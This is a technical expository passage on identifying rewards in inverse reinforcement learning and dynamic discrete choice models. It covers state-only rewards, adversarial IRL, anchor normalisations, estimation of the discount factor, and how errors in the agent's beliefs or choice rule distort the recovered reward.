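The restriction is just as strict in Cao and colleagues' continuous problem, where actions shift the state linearly and the reward is quadratic. A state-only reward exists only if the agent's average action responds to the state at one particular rate. When the noise has a constant size, that rate exactly cancels the current state's effect on the next one, so the agent aims for the same destination wherever it starts. An agent with no penalty for moving has no reason to stop short of that destination, so if it adjusts gradually,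 its reward must penalise movement.

If no v solves the equations exactly, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the v with the smallest squared error, which in some sense makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible. For the agent with log-odds of 1 and 0, this gives v(1) − v(2) = 0.56 and a reward that is 0.5 higher for staying put than for moving. The method always produces an answer, so the analyst should check how much the reward still depends on actions before calling it state-only.

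A state-only reward may not be unique. Suppose some function ψ of the state has the same expected next value under every action. Adding ψ to v leaves all the equations satisfied and adds ψ(s) − γPψ(s,a) to the reward. This term does not depend on the action, so the reward is still state-only. Unless ψ is constant, the term is not constant either, because it is at least (1 − γ) times ψ's maximum where ψ is highest and at most (1 − γ) times ψ's minimum where ψ is lowest. So the state-only reward is unique up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions whose expected next value is the same under every action.

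Rolland and colleagues found the same condition for two agents with the same dynamics and different discount factors. Where it holds, an analyst can recover the reward up to a constant by either observing behaviour under a second discount factor or assuming that the reward depends only on the state. This is enough to predict behaviour under any new dynamics or discount factor.

The existence test fails to detect some action penalties. Take the agent that goes to state 1 with probability 0.73 from both states. A state-only reward that makes state 1 worth 1.11 more than state 2 fits this behaviour, but so does a reward that is equal in both states and 1 lower whenever the agent chooses "go to 2". If the two actions' destinations are swapped, the state-only reward implies that the agent will choose the original "go to 2" action 73 per cent of the time, because it now leads to state 1, whereas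 the action penalty implies that it will still choose that action only 27 per cent of the time.

### Linked states

Checking the uniqueness condition takes a rank calculation, but in environments where every action has only one possible outcome, a diagram of the possible moves is enough. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach each of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. In these environments, a state-only reward is unique up to a constant if and only if all states are linked.

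If one action leads from s to x and another from s to y, a function whose next value is the same under both actions must have the same value at x and y. Chains of such links connect all the states, so the function is constant.

The two-state world passes, because the agent can reach both states from state 1. The chessboard grid that wraps around at its edges fails, because squares are linked only to others of the same colour.

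With random outcomes, linked states are not enough to recover the reward. If an agent has only one action, its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, even if that action can lead to any state and so links them all. The test also fails in the three-state example from the previous section, where all the states are linked but both actions give the same chance of reaching state 3. A function that is 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere then has the same expected next value under both actions. Cao and colleagues show that the linked-states test still works if each state has at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. The three-state example does not meet this condition because it has two actions and three possible next states.

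Cao and colleagues developed this test to correct an earlier condition, decomposability, from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017). Decomposability requires that one can separate a function of the current state from a function of the next state given only their sum. According to Cao and colleagues, its definition is imprecise about the role of actions, and on some readings the condition is too weak for the result to hold.

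### Separating reward from shaping with a classifier

Fu and colleagues wanted a method that works with neural networks and unknown dynamics. They trained a learner to imitate an expert while a classifier tried to tell the two apart. The classifier gives each transition a score,

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g is meant to become the reward and h the shaping. It then estimates the probability that the transition came from the expert as exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π is the learner's current policy. Dividing by the learner's own probability stops the classifier from crediting an action to the expert when the learner takes it just as often.

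Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the learner acts, and logistic regression adjusts g and h so that the classifier better separates the expert's transitions from the learner's. In the second, the learner improves its policy using the classifier's log-odds, f − log π, as the reward. The −log π term supplies the entropy bonus. Training converges when the learner behaves like the expert and the best classifier assigns every transition a probability of one half, which requires f = log π(a|s).

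If f could be any function of the state and action, the method would recover log π as the reward. As earlier sections showed, an agent with that reward would keep its old policy in every new environment. Fu and colleagues report several cases where this reward only encouraged mimicry after the environment changed. The split into g and h is meant to prevent this. With a state-only reward, deterministic transitions and λ = 1, the expert's log π(a|s) equals r(s) + γv(s') − v(s), so g = r and h = v is a solution. If all states are linked, it is the only solution, up to constants.

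Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward which gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is too strong as worded. If the true reward penalizes some actions, it doesn't depend only on the state, but it still gives the right policy under all dynamics. So does any reward that differs from it by φ(s) − γφ(s') on each transition.

Fu and colleagues learned a reward in one environment, then used it to train a new policy in another with significantly different dynamics. They report that state-only rewards still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed. One comparison method, generative adversarial imitation learning, copies a policy without recovering a reward. It did about as well as their method when nothing changed, but far worse when the dynamics changed. Fu and colleagues also recovered the true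 reward in small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent earned 1 for acting in one particular state. That reward was state-only by construction, so the result is evidence that the method works when its main assumption is true, but not of how often that assumption is true.

Later work has focused on when the guarantee applies. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates it: if the true reward depends only on the state, g matches it up to a constant. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that some environments satisfy decomposability but still do not yield a transferable reward. It proposes a different condition, that P − I has rank n − 1, where P is the n × n matrix of state-to-state transition probabilities and I is the identity matrix. This cannot replace Cao and colleagues' condition because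 it does not compare actions. For example, it holds for an agent that has only one action and eventually gets from any state to any other, even though that agent's behaviour reveals nothing about its reward.

Kang gives the most complete list of requirements. The true reward and g must both be state-only, every action must have a deterministic outcome, all states must be linked, and training must reach the exact equilibrium. He shows that the ambiguity can return if any of these requirements is not met.

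The requirement that each action have a certain outcome is the easiest to overlook. Suppose "go to 2" lands in state 1 half the time. The expert's log-probability of choosing it is a single number, but the score f depends on where the agent lands unless h(1) = h(2). If they are equal, f is the same for both actions, so it can only match an expert who chooses each with equal probability. Kang describes a fix by Zhan, Wu and colleagues, who replace h at the state reached with its average over next states, computed from a learned model of the dynamics. The score can then match log π, up to errors in the model. The reward is still unique only if constants are the only functions whose expected value at the next state is the same under every action, which is again Cao and colleagues' condition.

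### A constant reward and an approaching deadline

An agent that knows its deadline changes its behaviour as the deadline nears. If its reward may also change from step to step, the deadline does not help the analyst, as an earlier section explained. If the reward stays constant, the same reward must explain the policy at every step. The last step is especially informative because nothing comes after it, so the agent compares only immediate payoffs, as it would with γ = 0. Its earlier choices then show how it values the future.

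With a deadline and γ = 0.9, the two-state agent with reward B chooses between the states with equal probability until the last step, when it almost always goes to state 1. An analyst who sees only the final two steps can work backwards from the last step, which gives the difference in immediate reward, d = 9. The equal probabilities at the step before imply d − 0.9Δ = 0, so Δ = v(2) − v(1) = 10. An agent with reward A would choose with equal probability at both steps.

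Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this problem for actions with deterministic outcomes. Without discounting, a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 follows each path with a probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward, so the log of the ratio between two paths' probabilities is the difference in their totals. Kim and colleagues call a problem weakly identifiable if the data determine the path totals up to a constant, and strongly identifiable if they determine the reward of every state-action pair up to a constant. Recovering the individual rewards from the path totals means solving linear equations whose coefficients count how often each path uses each state-action pair. If the matrix of these counts has full rank, the totals determine the individual rewards.

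They warn that researchers often apply the exponential formula to random dynamics, where it can be false. Suppose every action leads to a state drawn uniformly at random, and one state has a reward 10 higher than any other. The agent can't influence where it goes, so it chooses its actions at random, as it would if all states had the same reward. The formula wrongly implies that the agent will strongly favour paths through the state with the higher reward.

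Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random dynamics and to a known final payoff, using two conditions. An environment has full access at horizon T if, from the starting state, the agent could be in any state when it makes its last decision. The reward is not determined unless the environment has full access at horizon T or a longer one. The environment has full action-rank if there are n plans (fixed sequences of actions) whose lists of expected discounted visits N(s) to each state s are linearly independent.

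Each plan supplies an equation. Let v(s) now be the soft value with one step left, and V₀ the soft value at the start. The softmax rule holds for every action, including those the agent rarely takes, so following any plan gives

V₀ = Σ N(s) v(s) + terms the analyst can compute.

With n independent lists of visits, these equations determine v for each possible V₀. All plans have the same total number of discounted visits, so changing V₀ only adds a constant to v. Cao and colleagues prove that full access and full action-rank determine a time-constant reward up to a constant, and that full access alone is not enough.

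They illustrate this with three states. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B it can only go to A, and from C only to B. It starts in A, and there is no discounting. Its round trips take two steps (A, B, A) or three (A, C, B, A). These lengths have no common factor, so by combining round trips the agent can be in any state at the same late time. Their general bound guarantees that seven steps are enough, and the paths in their example have these numbers of visits:

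| Path | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B A C B A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A B A C B A C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The first and third rows are the same, but the remaining three are independent, so the reward is determined.

Shorter horizons show what the rank condition adds. With four steps, the possible paths are A B A B, A B A C and A C B A. They can end in any of the three states, so the agent has full access. But each path spends exactly two steps in A, so a bonus for being in A raises every total equally and does not affect behaviour. With five steps, A B A B A spends three steps in A and the other paths spend two, so behaviour reveals the bonus. Discounting would also make the totals differ at four steps, because the route through C returns to A one step later. If γ is close to 1, though, the totals differ only slightly, and small errors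 in the estimated policy become large errors in the reward.

If C led back to A instead of B, the agent would be in A on every second step whatever it did, and no horizon would be long enough. When outcomes are deterministic, the simplest case in which some horizon is long enough is one where the agent can stay in its starting state. If it can reach every other state from there within d steps, a horizon of d + 1 is enough. The two-state world has d = 1, so two steps were enough to settle the choice between A and B. Random outcomes add no difficulty if each state has as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

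This requires many short episodes, because a single long record contains only one approach to a deadline. The assumption of a constant reward is partly testable. If it holds in the two-state world, the log-odds of "go to 1" must change by the same amount in both states from one step to the next, because only the future's contribution to the log-odds changes, and that contribution is the same from either state.

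That test cannot detect a mistake about the final payoff. Suppose an agent has reward A, so it does not care where it spends its time, but it gets 10 for finishing in state 1. Discounted by one step, this payoff is worth 9 at the last choice, so the agent goes to state 1 with probability 0.9999. At earlier steps it chooses each state with probability 0.5, because it can reach the payoff from either one. An agent with reward B and no final payoff behaves identically, for any number of steps. An analyst who wrongly sets the final payoff to zero will therefore recover reward B, which fails when there is no deadline and the discount factor changes. The same problem could arise with workers nearing retirement if the analyst misjudges what they receive when they leave.

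### Normalisations always return an answer

Economists usually fix some of the payoffs directly. Van der Laan and colleagues describe a general version. The analyst picks a reference policy ν and a function g(s) (unrelated to Fu's g), and assumes that the average payoff under ν in each state is known:

Σ ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s), summing over actions a.

They prove in Theorem 2 that, for any ν and g, exactly one compatible reward satisfies this condition. If ν always takes the same action in a given state, that action is an anchor with payoff g(s). If ν chooses uniformly and g is zero, the payoffs in each state sum to zero.

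The calculation is an ordinary policy evaluation. Set λ = 1 and find the Q-function q of policy ν when the reward is log π(a|s) − g(s). The normalised reward is then

r(s,a) = g(s) + q(s,a) − Σ ν(b|s) q(s,b), summing over actions b.

This works because averaging the formula for compatible rewards over ν gives n equations in the n unknown values v(s). In the solution, v(s) is minus the value of ν at s when the reward is log π − g.

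*Deep PQR* (2020), by Geng and colleagues, implements the anchor version with neural networks and without a separate model of the dynamics. It first estimates the policy, then finds the anchor action's Q-value by repeated regression. Each round predicts g(s) plus γ times the next state's soft value, which is the previous estimate of the anchor's Q-value there minus the log of the anchor's probability. For the coin-flipping agent with an anchor payoff of zero, the successive estimates are 0, 0.62, 1.19 and so on, approaching 6.24. The log-odds of the other actions relative to the anchor then give their Q-values, and a final regression subtracts the discounted future value to leave the reward. The repeated regression uses only transitions that follow the anchor action, so it has little data if the agent rarely takes that action.

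Theorem 2 guarantees that a normalised reward exists whether or not the assumed payoffs are true. That reward reproduces the observed policy exactly, so a single policy can never be evidence against the assumed payoffs. A policy can be evidence against the state-only assumption, because there may be no state-only reward that fits it.

Suppose we set the reward for "go to 1" to zero in both states for the coin-flipping agent. "Go to 1" leads to the same place from both states and is equally probable in both, so v(1) must equal v(2). The recovered reward is then zero for every action in both states, which differs from reward A only by a constant. At γ∗ = 0.5 it implies that the agent will go to state 1 half the time, but if reward B is true, the agent will go there 98.2 per cent of the time.

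The mistake was assuming that "go to 1" has the same reward in both states. Under reward B, its reward is 10 higher in state 2. If the true difference is x, the agent's log-odds of "go to 1" at γ∗ = 0.5 are (0.9 − 0.5)x = 0.4x. The true probability is therefore 60 per cent for a difference of 1 and 88 per cent for a difference of 5. Requiring the rewards to sum to zero gives the same constant reward and the same wrong forecast, so the agreement between the two conventions is not evidence that either is right.

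Conventions can also disagree badly. For the agent that goes to state 1 with probability 0.73 from both states, the assumptions discussed so far give these results:

| Assumption | Recovered reward, up to a constant | Forecast of "go to 1" at γ∗ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The reward depends only on the state | State 1 pays 1.11 more than state 2 | 64% |
| "Go to 1" pays zero | "Go to 2" costs 1 | 73% |
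| Payoffs sum to zero in each state | "Go to 1" pays 0.5 and "go to 2" costs 0.5 | 73% |
| Staying put pays zero | Moving to state 2 costs 10 and moving to state 1 pays 10 | 99% |

All four rewards fit the observed behaviour exactly. The most extreme one comes from assuming that staying put has zero reward, which sounds like the most harmless restriction. The agent chooses to stay less often in state 2 than in state 1, and if staying has zero reward in both states, only large rewards for moving can explain this.

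The anchor assumption helps with a new discount factor or new dynamics only if it is right about how the anchor's payoff varies from state to state. The assumption fixes n numbers. One of them, the overall level, can be wrong without affecting predicted choices in any environment, but the other n − 1 determine how the payoff varies. Kang describes the assumption as "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it does not limit the preferences that the model can represent. That description is right for choices in the observed environment.

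### What can support an anchor

Before defending an anchor, the analyst can check whether the answer depends on it. If the question passes the tests described earlier, any normalisation gives the same answer. Otherwise, the analyst can recompute the forecast for a range of plausible functions g to see how accurate the anchor has to be.

Measured rewards are the best support for the restriction. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest using auxiliary data on the rewards for actions drawn from the reference policy ν, and setting g(s) to the average recorded reward in each state. Rewards for other actions do not have to be measured. For the coin-flipping agent, records showing that the reward for "go to 1" is 10 higher in state 2 would be enough to recover reward B.

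Kang's example of an anchor is replacing a bus engine in Rust's study, with the analyst specifying the cost instead of estimating it. Invoices could show that a new engine costs the same however worn the old one is. This matters more than the price itself, because a payoff that is equal in every state only shifts the level of the reward. If the payoff varies between states, the analyst must also convert money into the units in which λ = 1. Invoices may also miss part of the payoff. If old buses break down on the road and new ones don't, the full cost of replacement could depend on mileage even if the price of an engine doesn't.

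Domain knowledge can justify an anchor when there are no measurements. Van der Laan and colleagues give the example of an outside option, such as declining to take part, which may reasonably have an immediate reward of zero. The argument is weaker when the option's payoff depends on the state. For example, a firm that leaves a market may sell its equipment at a price that depends on the equipment's condition.

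The analyst can also normalise values instead of payoffs. If the value of following ν is known to be h(s) in each state, the Bellman equation converts this into the required average payoff:

g(s) = h(s) − γ Σ ν(a|s) P(s'|s,a) h(s'), summing over actions a and next states s'.

Market prices may supply such values for assets that people trade, as farmland prices did for Kalouptsidi and colleagues.

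We can test the normalisation if we have more evidence than it needs. A second agent with γ = 0.5 who goes to state 1 98.2 per cent of the time would refute the zero anchor, provided that both agents have the same reward. Measuring the reward for a second action also helps. If the reward for "go to 1" is 10 higher in state 2 than in state 1, and the coin-flipping agent's discount factor is 0.9, then the reward for "go to 2" must be 9 lower than for "go to 1" in each state. A measured gap of 8 would mean that something in the model is wrong, possibly the agent's discount factor, which would be 0.8 if everything else were right.

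## When the discount factor or the agent's way of deciding is unknown

So far the analyst has known both γ and how the agent turns rewards into choices. A mistake about either can change the recovered reward without making it fit the observed behaviour any worse. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025) report in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* that most economists assume a value for γ, usually between 0.9 and 0.99 a year. They cite several recent studies that estimated γ instead and found values below 0.9.

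### One policy fits every discount factor

For any discount factor γ and any function v, the reward r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γPv(s,a) reproduces the policy π, so the policy alone does not identify γ. Setting v = 0 gives the reward λ log π, which is the same at every γ. Knowing the payoff of an anchor action does not identify γ either because, as Magnac and Thesmar showed, each γ then has exactly one compatible reward.

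A small model of work decisions from *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) illustrates the problem. A worker is a novice, a learner or seasoned. Working moves a novice or learner up a level with probability 0.75, and not working moves a learner or seasoned worker down a level with probability 0.5. The reward is zero for not working, −0.5 for working as a novice or learner, and 0.5 for working when seasoned. With a discount factor γ of 0.8 and λ = 1, novices work 44 per cent of the time, learners 56 per cent and seasoned workers 71 per cent.

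Suppose an analyst knows these percentages and the transition probabilities, and correctly sets the payoff for not working to zero. The table shows what payoff for working the analyst would recover under each of four assumptions about γ. The last column gives the forecast of how often seasoned workers would work if skills no longer faded.

| Assumed γ | Novice | Learner | Seasoned | Seasoned workers who work if skills don't fade |
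|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 71% |
| 0.5 | −0.38 | −0.09 | 0.72 | 67% |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 0.95 | −0.59 | −0.84 | 0.31 | 58% |

Every row reproduces the observed percentages exactly. The forecasts differ because a seasoned worker has two reasons to work, the immediate payoff and the risk of losing her skills. If skills stop fading, only the payoff is left. An analyst who assumes too low a γ attributes too much of her behaviour to the payoff, and so expects her to work more than she will.

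### Equal payoffs and different futures

Applied economists often estimate γ by comparing choices that have the same immediate payoff but different futures. If learners and novices get the same immediate payoff for working, and learners work more, the difference must come from what they expect later. Abbring and Daljord call the assumption of equal payoffs an exclusion restriction and derive an equation for γ from it.

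Let a₀ be the anchor action, with a payoff of zero in every state, let P₀ be its transition matrix, and set λ = 1. Applying the formula for compatible rewards to a₀ gives v = m + γP₀v, where m(s) = −log π(a₀|s). So

v = (I − γP₀)⁻¹ m,

which the analyst can compute for any γ. Subtracting the formula for a₀ from the one for another action a gives

r(s,a) = L(s) − γD(s).

Here L(s) is the log-odds of choosing a over a₀, and D(s) = Pv(s,a) − Pv(s,a₀) is the extra value that a leads to at the next step. If a has the same payoff in states x and y, then

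L(x) − L(y) = γ [ D(x) − D(y) ].

The left-hand side comes from observed choices, and the right-hand side contains only observed probabilities and γ. In the worker example, the log-odds of working are 0.49 higher for learners than for novices. The right-hand side is 0.20 at γ = 0.5, 0.49 at γ = 0.8 and 0.75 at γ = 0.95. It rises with γ, so γ = 0.8 is the only solution.

The solution is not always unique, because D also depends on γ. Abbring and Daljord construct an example with three states and two actions in which the log-odds differ by 0.04, and both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 satisfy the equation. The agent gives the future less weight at γ = 0.34, but the two futures differ by 0.12, compared with 0.04 at γ = 0.95, so the product of γ and the difference is about 0.04 in both cases.

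The number of solutions is still limited. The right-hand side is a power series in γ, and a non-constant power series can take a given value only at isolated points. Abbring and Daljord conclude that only finitely many discount factors are possible below any bound less than 1. This requires either that the log-odds differ between the two situations or that the futures would differ even for an agent with γ close to zero. Hao and colleagues describe a later refinement, in which multiplying both sides by the determinant of I − γP₀ gives a polynomial whose degree is at most the number of states, so there are no more solutions than states.

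In some problems, taking the anchor action at the next step erases any effect of the current choice on later states. The equation is then linear in γ and has at most one solution. If erasing the effect takes ρ steps, there are at most ρ solutions. In Rust's bus study, replacing the engine resets the mileage to zero, so one step is enough. The analyst would still have to assume that a bus costs the same to run at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord admit is questionable.

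Magnac and Thesmar had proposed a condition that always gives a linear equation. It compares a plan that takes action a and then the anchor with a plan that takes the anchor twice, and requires the difference in their values to be the same in both states. This is hard to defend because the difference includes future payoffs as well as present ones. In the worker example, the condition would require γ to be about 2. Abbring and Daljord note that applied papers often cite Magnac and Thesmar's result as if it covered equal immediate payoffs.

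### Where such comparisons come from

American drug insurance provides an example of an exclusion restriction. In the data that Finkelstein and colleagues studied, patients paid 25 per cent of their drug costs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then paid the full cost until it reached $5,726. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only after passing the $2,510 threshold, while one who looked ahead would cut back when getting close to it. The restriction is that a given prescription has the same immediate payoff at two spending levels below the threshold. Rossi's study of petrol loyalty schemes supports a similar comparison. If points don't affect the immediate payoff from buying petrol, customers who buy more often as they near a reward reveal how much they discount it.

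The comparison can identify the discount factor γ only if it changes something the agent cares about. A firm that can enter and leave a market for free can maximise each year's profit separately, so we cannot infer γ from its decisions, even if future demand varies greatly.

Combining several exclusion restrictions may identify the discount factor γ even when each alone leaves two possible values. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, the solutions are 0.17 and 0.90 for one restriction and 0.07 and 0.90 for another, so γ must be 0.90. With sampling error, the restrictions may no longer share a solution. When Abbring and Daljord added noise to the choice data, the solutions became 0.16 and 0.91 for one restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other. They therefore recommend reporting all the values that the data can't reject. In this example those were 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91, so the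 agent could be either very impatient or quite patient.

Unlike an anchor, an exclusion restriction can conflict with the data. If no γ between 0 and 1 solves the equation, at least one assumption is false. But the equation may still have a solution when the restriction is false, and the analyst then gets the wrong γ and a reward that fits the data perfectly. The equation also relies on the anchor. Abbring and Daljord show that the anchor's payoff can be any constant, or can vary between states if the analyst knows how it varies. Unknown variation would bias the estimate of γ.

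The equation also assumes that the distribution of the private shocks is known. Abbring and Daljord cite Norets and Tang's result that if we assume only that the shocks are independent of the past and have a smooth distribution, every γ between 0 and 1 fits.

### Assumptions about the shape of the payoffs

An analyst who can't defend equal payoffs may be willing to assume that payoffs rise with experience, or that each extra unit of capital adds less than the last. Hao and colleagues show that these assumptions also narrow down γ. For each γ, the analyst computes the unique payoff table with the chosen anchor and checks whether it has the assumed shape.

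In the worker example, suppose the reward for working never falls with experience. This rules out the row for γ = 0.95, where a learner gets less than a novice. It rules out every other γ above 0.8 too, but allows every γ up to 0.8, so it gives an upper bound. Diminishing returns to experience would require the reward to rise no more from learner to seasoned than from novice to learner. No γ satisfies this, so the data would refute that assumption, which is false in this model.

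In general, assuming that two quantities are equal gives a polynomial equation in γ, which leaves a few isolated values. Assuming that one quantity is at least as large as another gives a polynomial inequality, which usually leaves a range of values. Some assumptions supply several equations. For example, assuming that a firm's entry cost is the same at every level of demand supplies another equation for each additional level. Assuming that payoffs double when all inputs double also supplies equations. Combining several equations can lower the degree of the polynomial and so the number of possible solutions.

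Economists more often assume a formula for payoffs, with a few unknown weights on measured quantities. *Joint Analysis of the Discount Factor and Payoff Parameters* (Komarova, Sanches and colleagues, 2018) estimates γ and these weights together. For a fixed γ, the differences in value between actions depend linearly on the weights, so ordinary least squares finds the weights that fit best. The analyst repeats this for every γ between 0 and 1 and plots the remaining error. The data determine γ if the error reaches zero at only one value, but not if the plot has a flat stretch at the bottom.

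Komarova and colleagues find that a mistaken normalisation does not bias γ in their setting. The reason can be seen in the earlier simulated monopolist, whose entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value can offset one another at any γ. Setting one of them to the wrong value therefore changes the other two but not the fit. γ can be estimated because these costs are assumed not to vary with demand. Komarova and colleagues applied the method to US cement producers, who chose whether to enter the market and at which of five capacity levels, and report estimating γ with reasonable precision.

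They also identify some payoffs without knowing γ. An incumbent and a newcomer that face the same demand have the same future once both are in the market, or once both are out. The difference between their log-odds of being in the market is therefore the part of the entry cost that a firm can't get back by leaving. If the incumbent stays with probability 0.9 and the newcomer enters with probability 0.5, this sunk cost is 2.2, whatever γ is. Splitting it into an entry cost and a scrap value still requires other information, such as the resale prices that Kalouptsidi used in a study of shipping.

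### Agents who change their minds

An agent with a constant γ discounts each additional step of delay by the same proportion. Experiments suggest that people don't, and hyperbolic discounting fits their choices better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive number. With k = 1, the first step of delay halves a reward's weight, from 1 to 1/2, but the second reduces it by only a third, from 1/2 to 1/3.

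*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. Going home is worth 0. If the agent divides a reward t steps away by t + 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before it buys the membership. Once it has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home. Its preference over the same future rewards has reversed only because time has passed. Exponential discounting, with a constant γ, is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

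The agent's behaviour depends on whether it foresees the reversal. A naive agent assumes it will stick to its current plan, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent chooses its best action given what it will actually do later. It knows it would not exercise, so it does not buy the membership. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute agent, which follows the plan it made at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises.

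They then have each kind of agent choose actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of its Q-values, and ask what an analyst can infer. They require every episode to end within a fixed number of steps, because otherwise hyperbolically discounted rewards can add up to infinity. For naive and sophisticated agents, as for agents with a constant γ, one number per state remains free. The differences between compatible rewards no longer have a simple formula, but the analyst can compute them by working back from the end of the episode.

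As with a change of γ, the ambiguity matters when someone uses the reward under another discount function. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 9 requires that, in at least one state, two actions give different chances of reaching some state that doesn't end the episode, and that the two discount functions put different relative weights on the first step of delay. Under these conditions, for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour under the first function but different behaviour under the second. The same holds if the second agent discounts exponentially and is strictly optimal.

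Theorem 9 does not apply to hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 and exponential discounting with γ = 0.5, because both halve a reward's weight after one step. Theorem 8 covers such pairs if the environment has enough states for an episode to reach a step where their weights differ. But it guarantees only that the problem arises in some environment, which may not be the one the analyst is interested in. Both theorems allow any reward table, so they do not show how far an anchor or a shape restriction would help.

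Economists have extended exclusion restrictions to a simpler model of the same behaviour, in which the agent discounts exponentially and also multiplies all future rewards by a factor β below 1. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses these restrictions to identify both β and the ordinary discount factor. Given both factors and the usual anchor, exactly one set of payoffs fits the choices.

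Treating a hyperbolic agent as exponential can make the analyst confidently wrong. Suppose the analyst sees the sophisticated agent decline the membership, and the gym then offers one at the same price that obliges members to exercise. An exponential agent never gains from losing an option, so no exponential reward that fits the first choice makes the second offer attractive. The real agent accepts the offer, because buying the membership and exercising is worth 1 to it before it buys, and the new terms stop it from backing out later. The naive agent pays for a membership and then goes home, so an exponential analyst who values going home at zero must conclude that it enjoys buying memberships.

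### How a wrong model enters the reward

To trace such errors, suppose that the agent is soft-optimal with discount factor γ and believes that the dynamics are P, while the analyst assumes γ′ and P′. The agent's policy satisfies λ log π = r − v + γPv, where v is its soft value function. The analyst picks some value function w and recovers r′ = λ log π + w − γ′P′w. Writing φ for w − v and substituting the first equation into the second gives

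r′ − r = [φ − γ′P′φ] + (γP − γ′P′)v.

The term in square brackets is the familiar ambiguity, a shaping term in the environment the analyst has assumed. The last term, which is new, is the agent's discounted expectation of the next state's value minus the discounted expectation the analyst attributes to the agent. The analyst's model can't account for this difference as future value, so it ends up in the immediate reward of each action.

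This error can remain even when other evidence determines φ. In the previous section's example, records showed that "go to 1" gives the coin-flipping agent 10 more reward in state 2 than in state 1. An analyst who assumes γ′ = 0.8 instead of the true 0.9 infers that "go to 2" gives 8 less reward than "go to 1", when the true difference is 9, and still reproduces the coin flips exactly.

The missing 1 causes a prediction error when the dynamics change. If every action fails half the time and leaves the agent where it is, the real agent goes to state 1 with probability 69 per cent, but the analyst, still using 0.8, predicts 79 per cent. This error is moderate, but the last term in the formula grows with v. If one state were worth 1,000 more than another, an error of only 0.01 in γ could shift an action's recovered reward by 10.

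In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate prove that no error in γ or P is small enough to be safe in general. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 that bounds how much an agent could lose by maximising one reward instead of the other. However small the error, for some true rewards the recovered reward can be at least about 0.5 away, which they describe as very large. For errors in γ, this holds in any environment with at least one state where the choice of action affects the next state.

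These are worst cases over all possible rewards, including ones with enormous shaping terms, so any guarantee requires restricting the reward. They don't show that a γ of 0.94 instead of 0.95 ruins a typical study. The same applies to Skalse and Abate's result that tiny changes in the observed policy can lead to large errors. Their proof relies on rewards that are almost zero everywhere. An agent with such a reward behaves almost randomly, and so does an agent with the opposite reward. They suggest ruling these out by setting a minimum size for the reward.

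### When the agent is wrong about the world

The same formula covers an agent with false beliefs. The agent chooses according to the P it believes, whereas the analyst usually estimates P from what really happens. Suppose that "go to 2" lands in state 1 half the time, but the two-state agent with reward B thinks that it always succeeds. The agent still chooses each action with equal probability. An analyst who has the same records about "go to 1" and assumes that the agent knows the real odds concludes that the reward for "go to 2" is only 4.5 lower than for "go to 1", since an attempt brings only half the future benefit.

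If someone tells the agent the truth, its probability of going to state 1 will be 98.9 per cent. The analyst, having assumed that the agent already knew, predicts no change. If someone repairs the action so that it always succeeds, the agent keeps choosing at random with equal probability, but the analyst predicts that it will go to state 1 only 1.1 per cent of the time. More data on the real transitions would make the analyst's estimate of P more accurate but would not improve either forecast. Evidence about the agent's beliefs, for example from a survey, would help.

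An agent may also be unaware of some of its options, and the analyst then interprets its failure to use them as dislike. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that mistakes about which options the agent was choosing from can be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

### When the choice rule is wrong

How much a wrong choice rule matters depends partly on what the analyst wants to know. Skalse and Abate first ask when the recovered reward still ranks all policies correctly in the observed environment. Any mistake in a model of strictly optimal choice can make the ranking wrong, while a soft-optimal model still gives the correct ranking if the only mistake is a wrong temperature, which multiplies the reward by a positive number.

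Identifying only the optimal policies is easier if the analyst models the agent's choice probabilities as a softmax of the optimal policy's Q-values, without an entropy bonus. The recovered reward then has the right optimal policies as long as the agent actually gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability. The analyst doesn't need to know how often the agent makes mistakes, or whether it makes worse mistakes less often. Soft-optimal agents can violate this condition, because the entropy bonus sometimes leads them to favour an action that isn't the best for reward alone.

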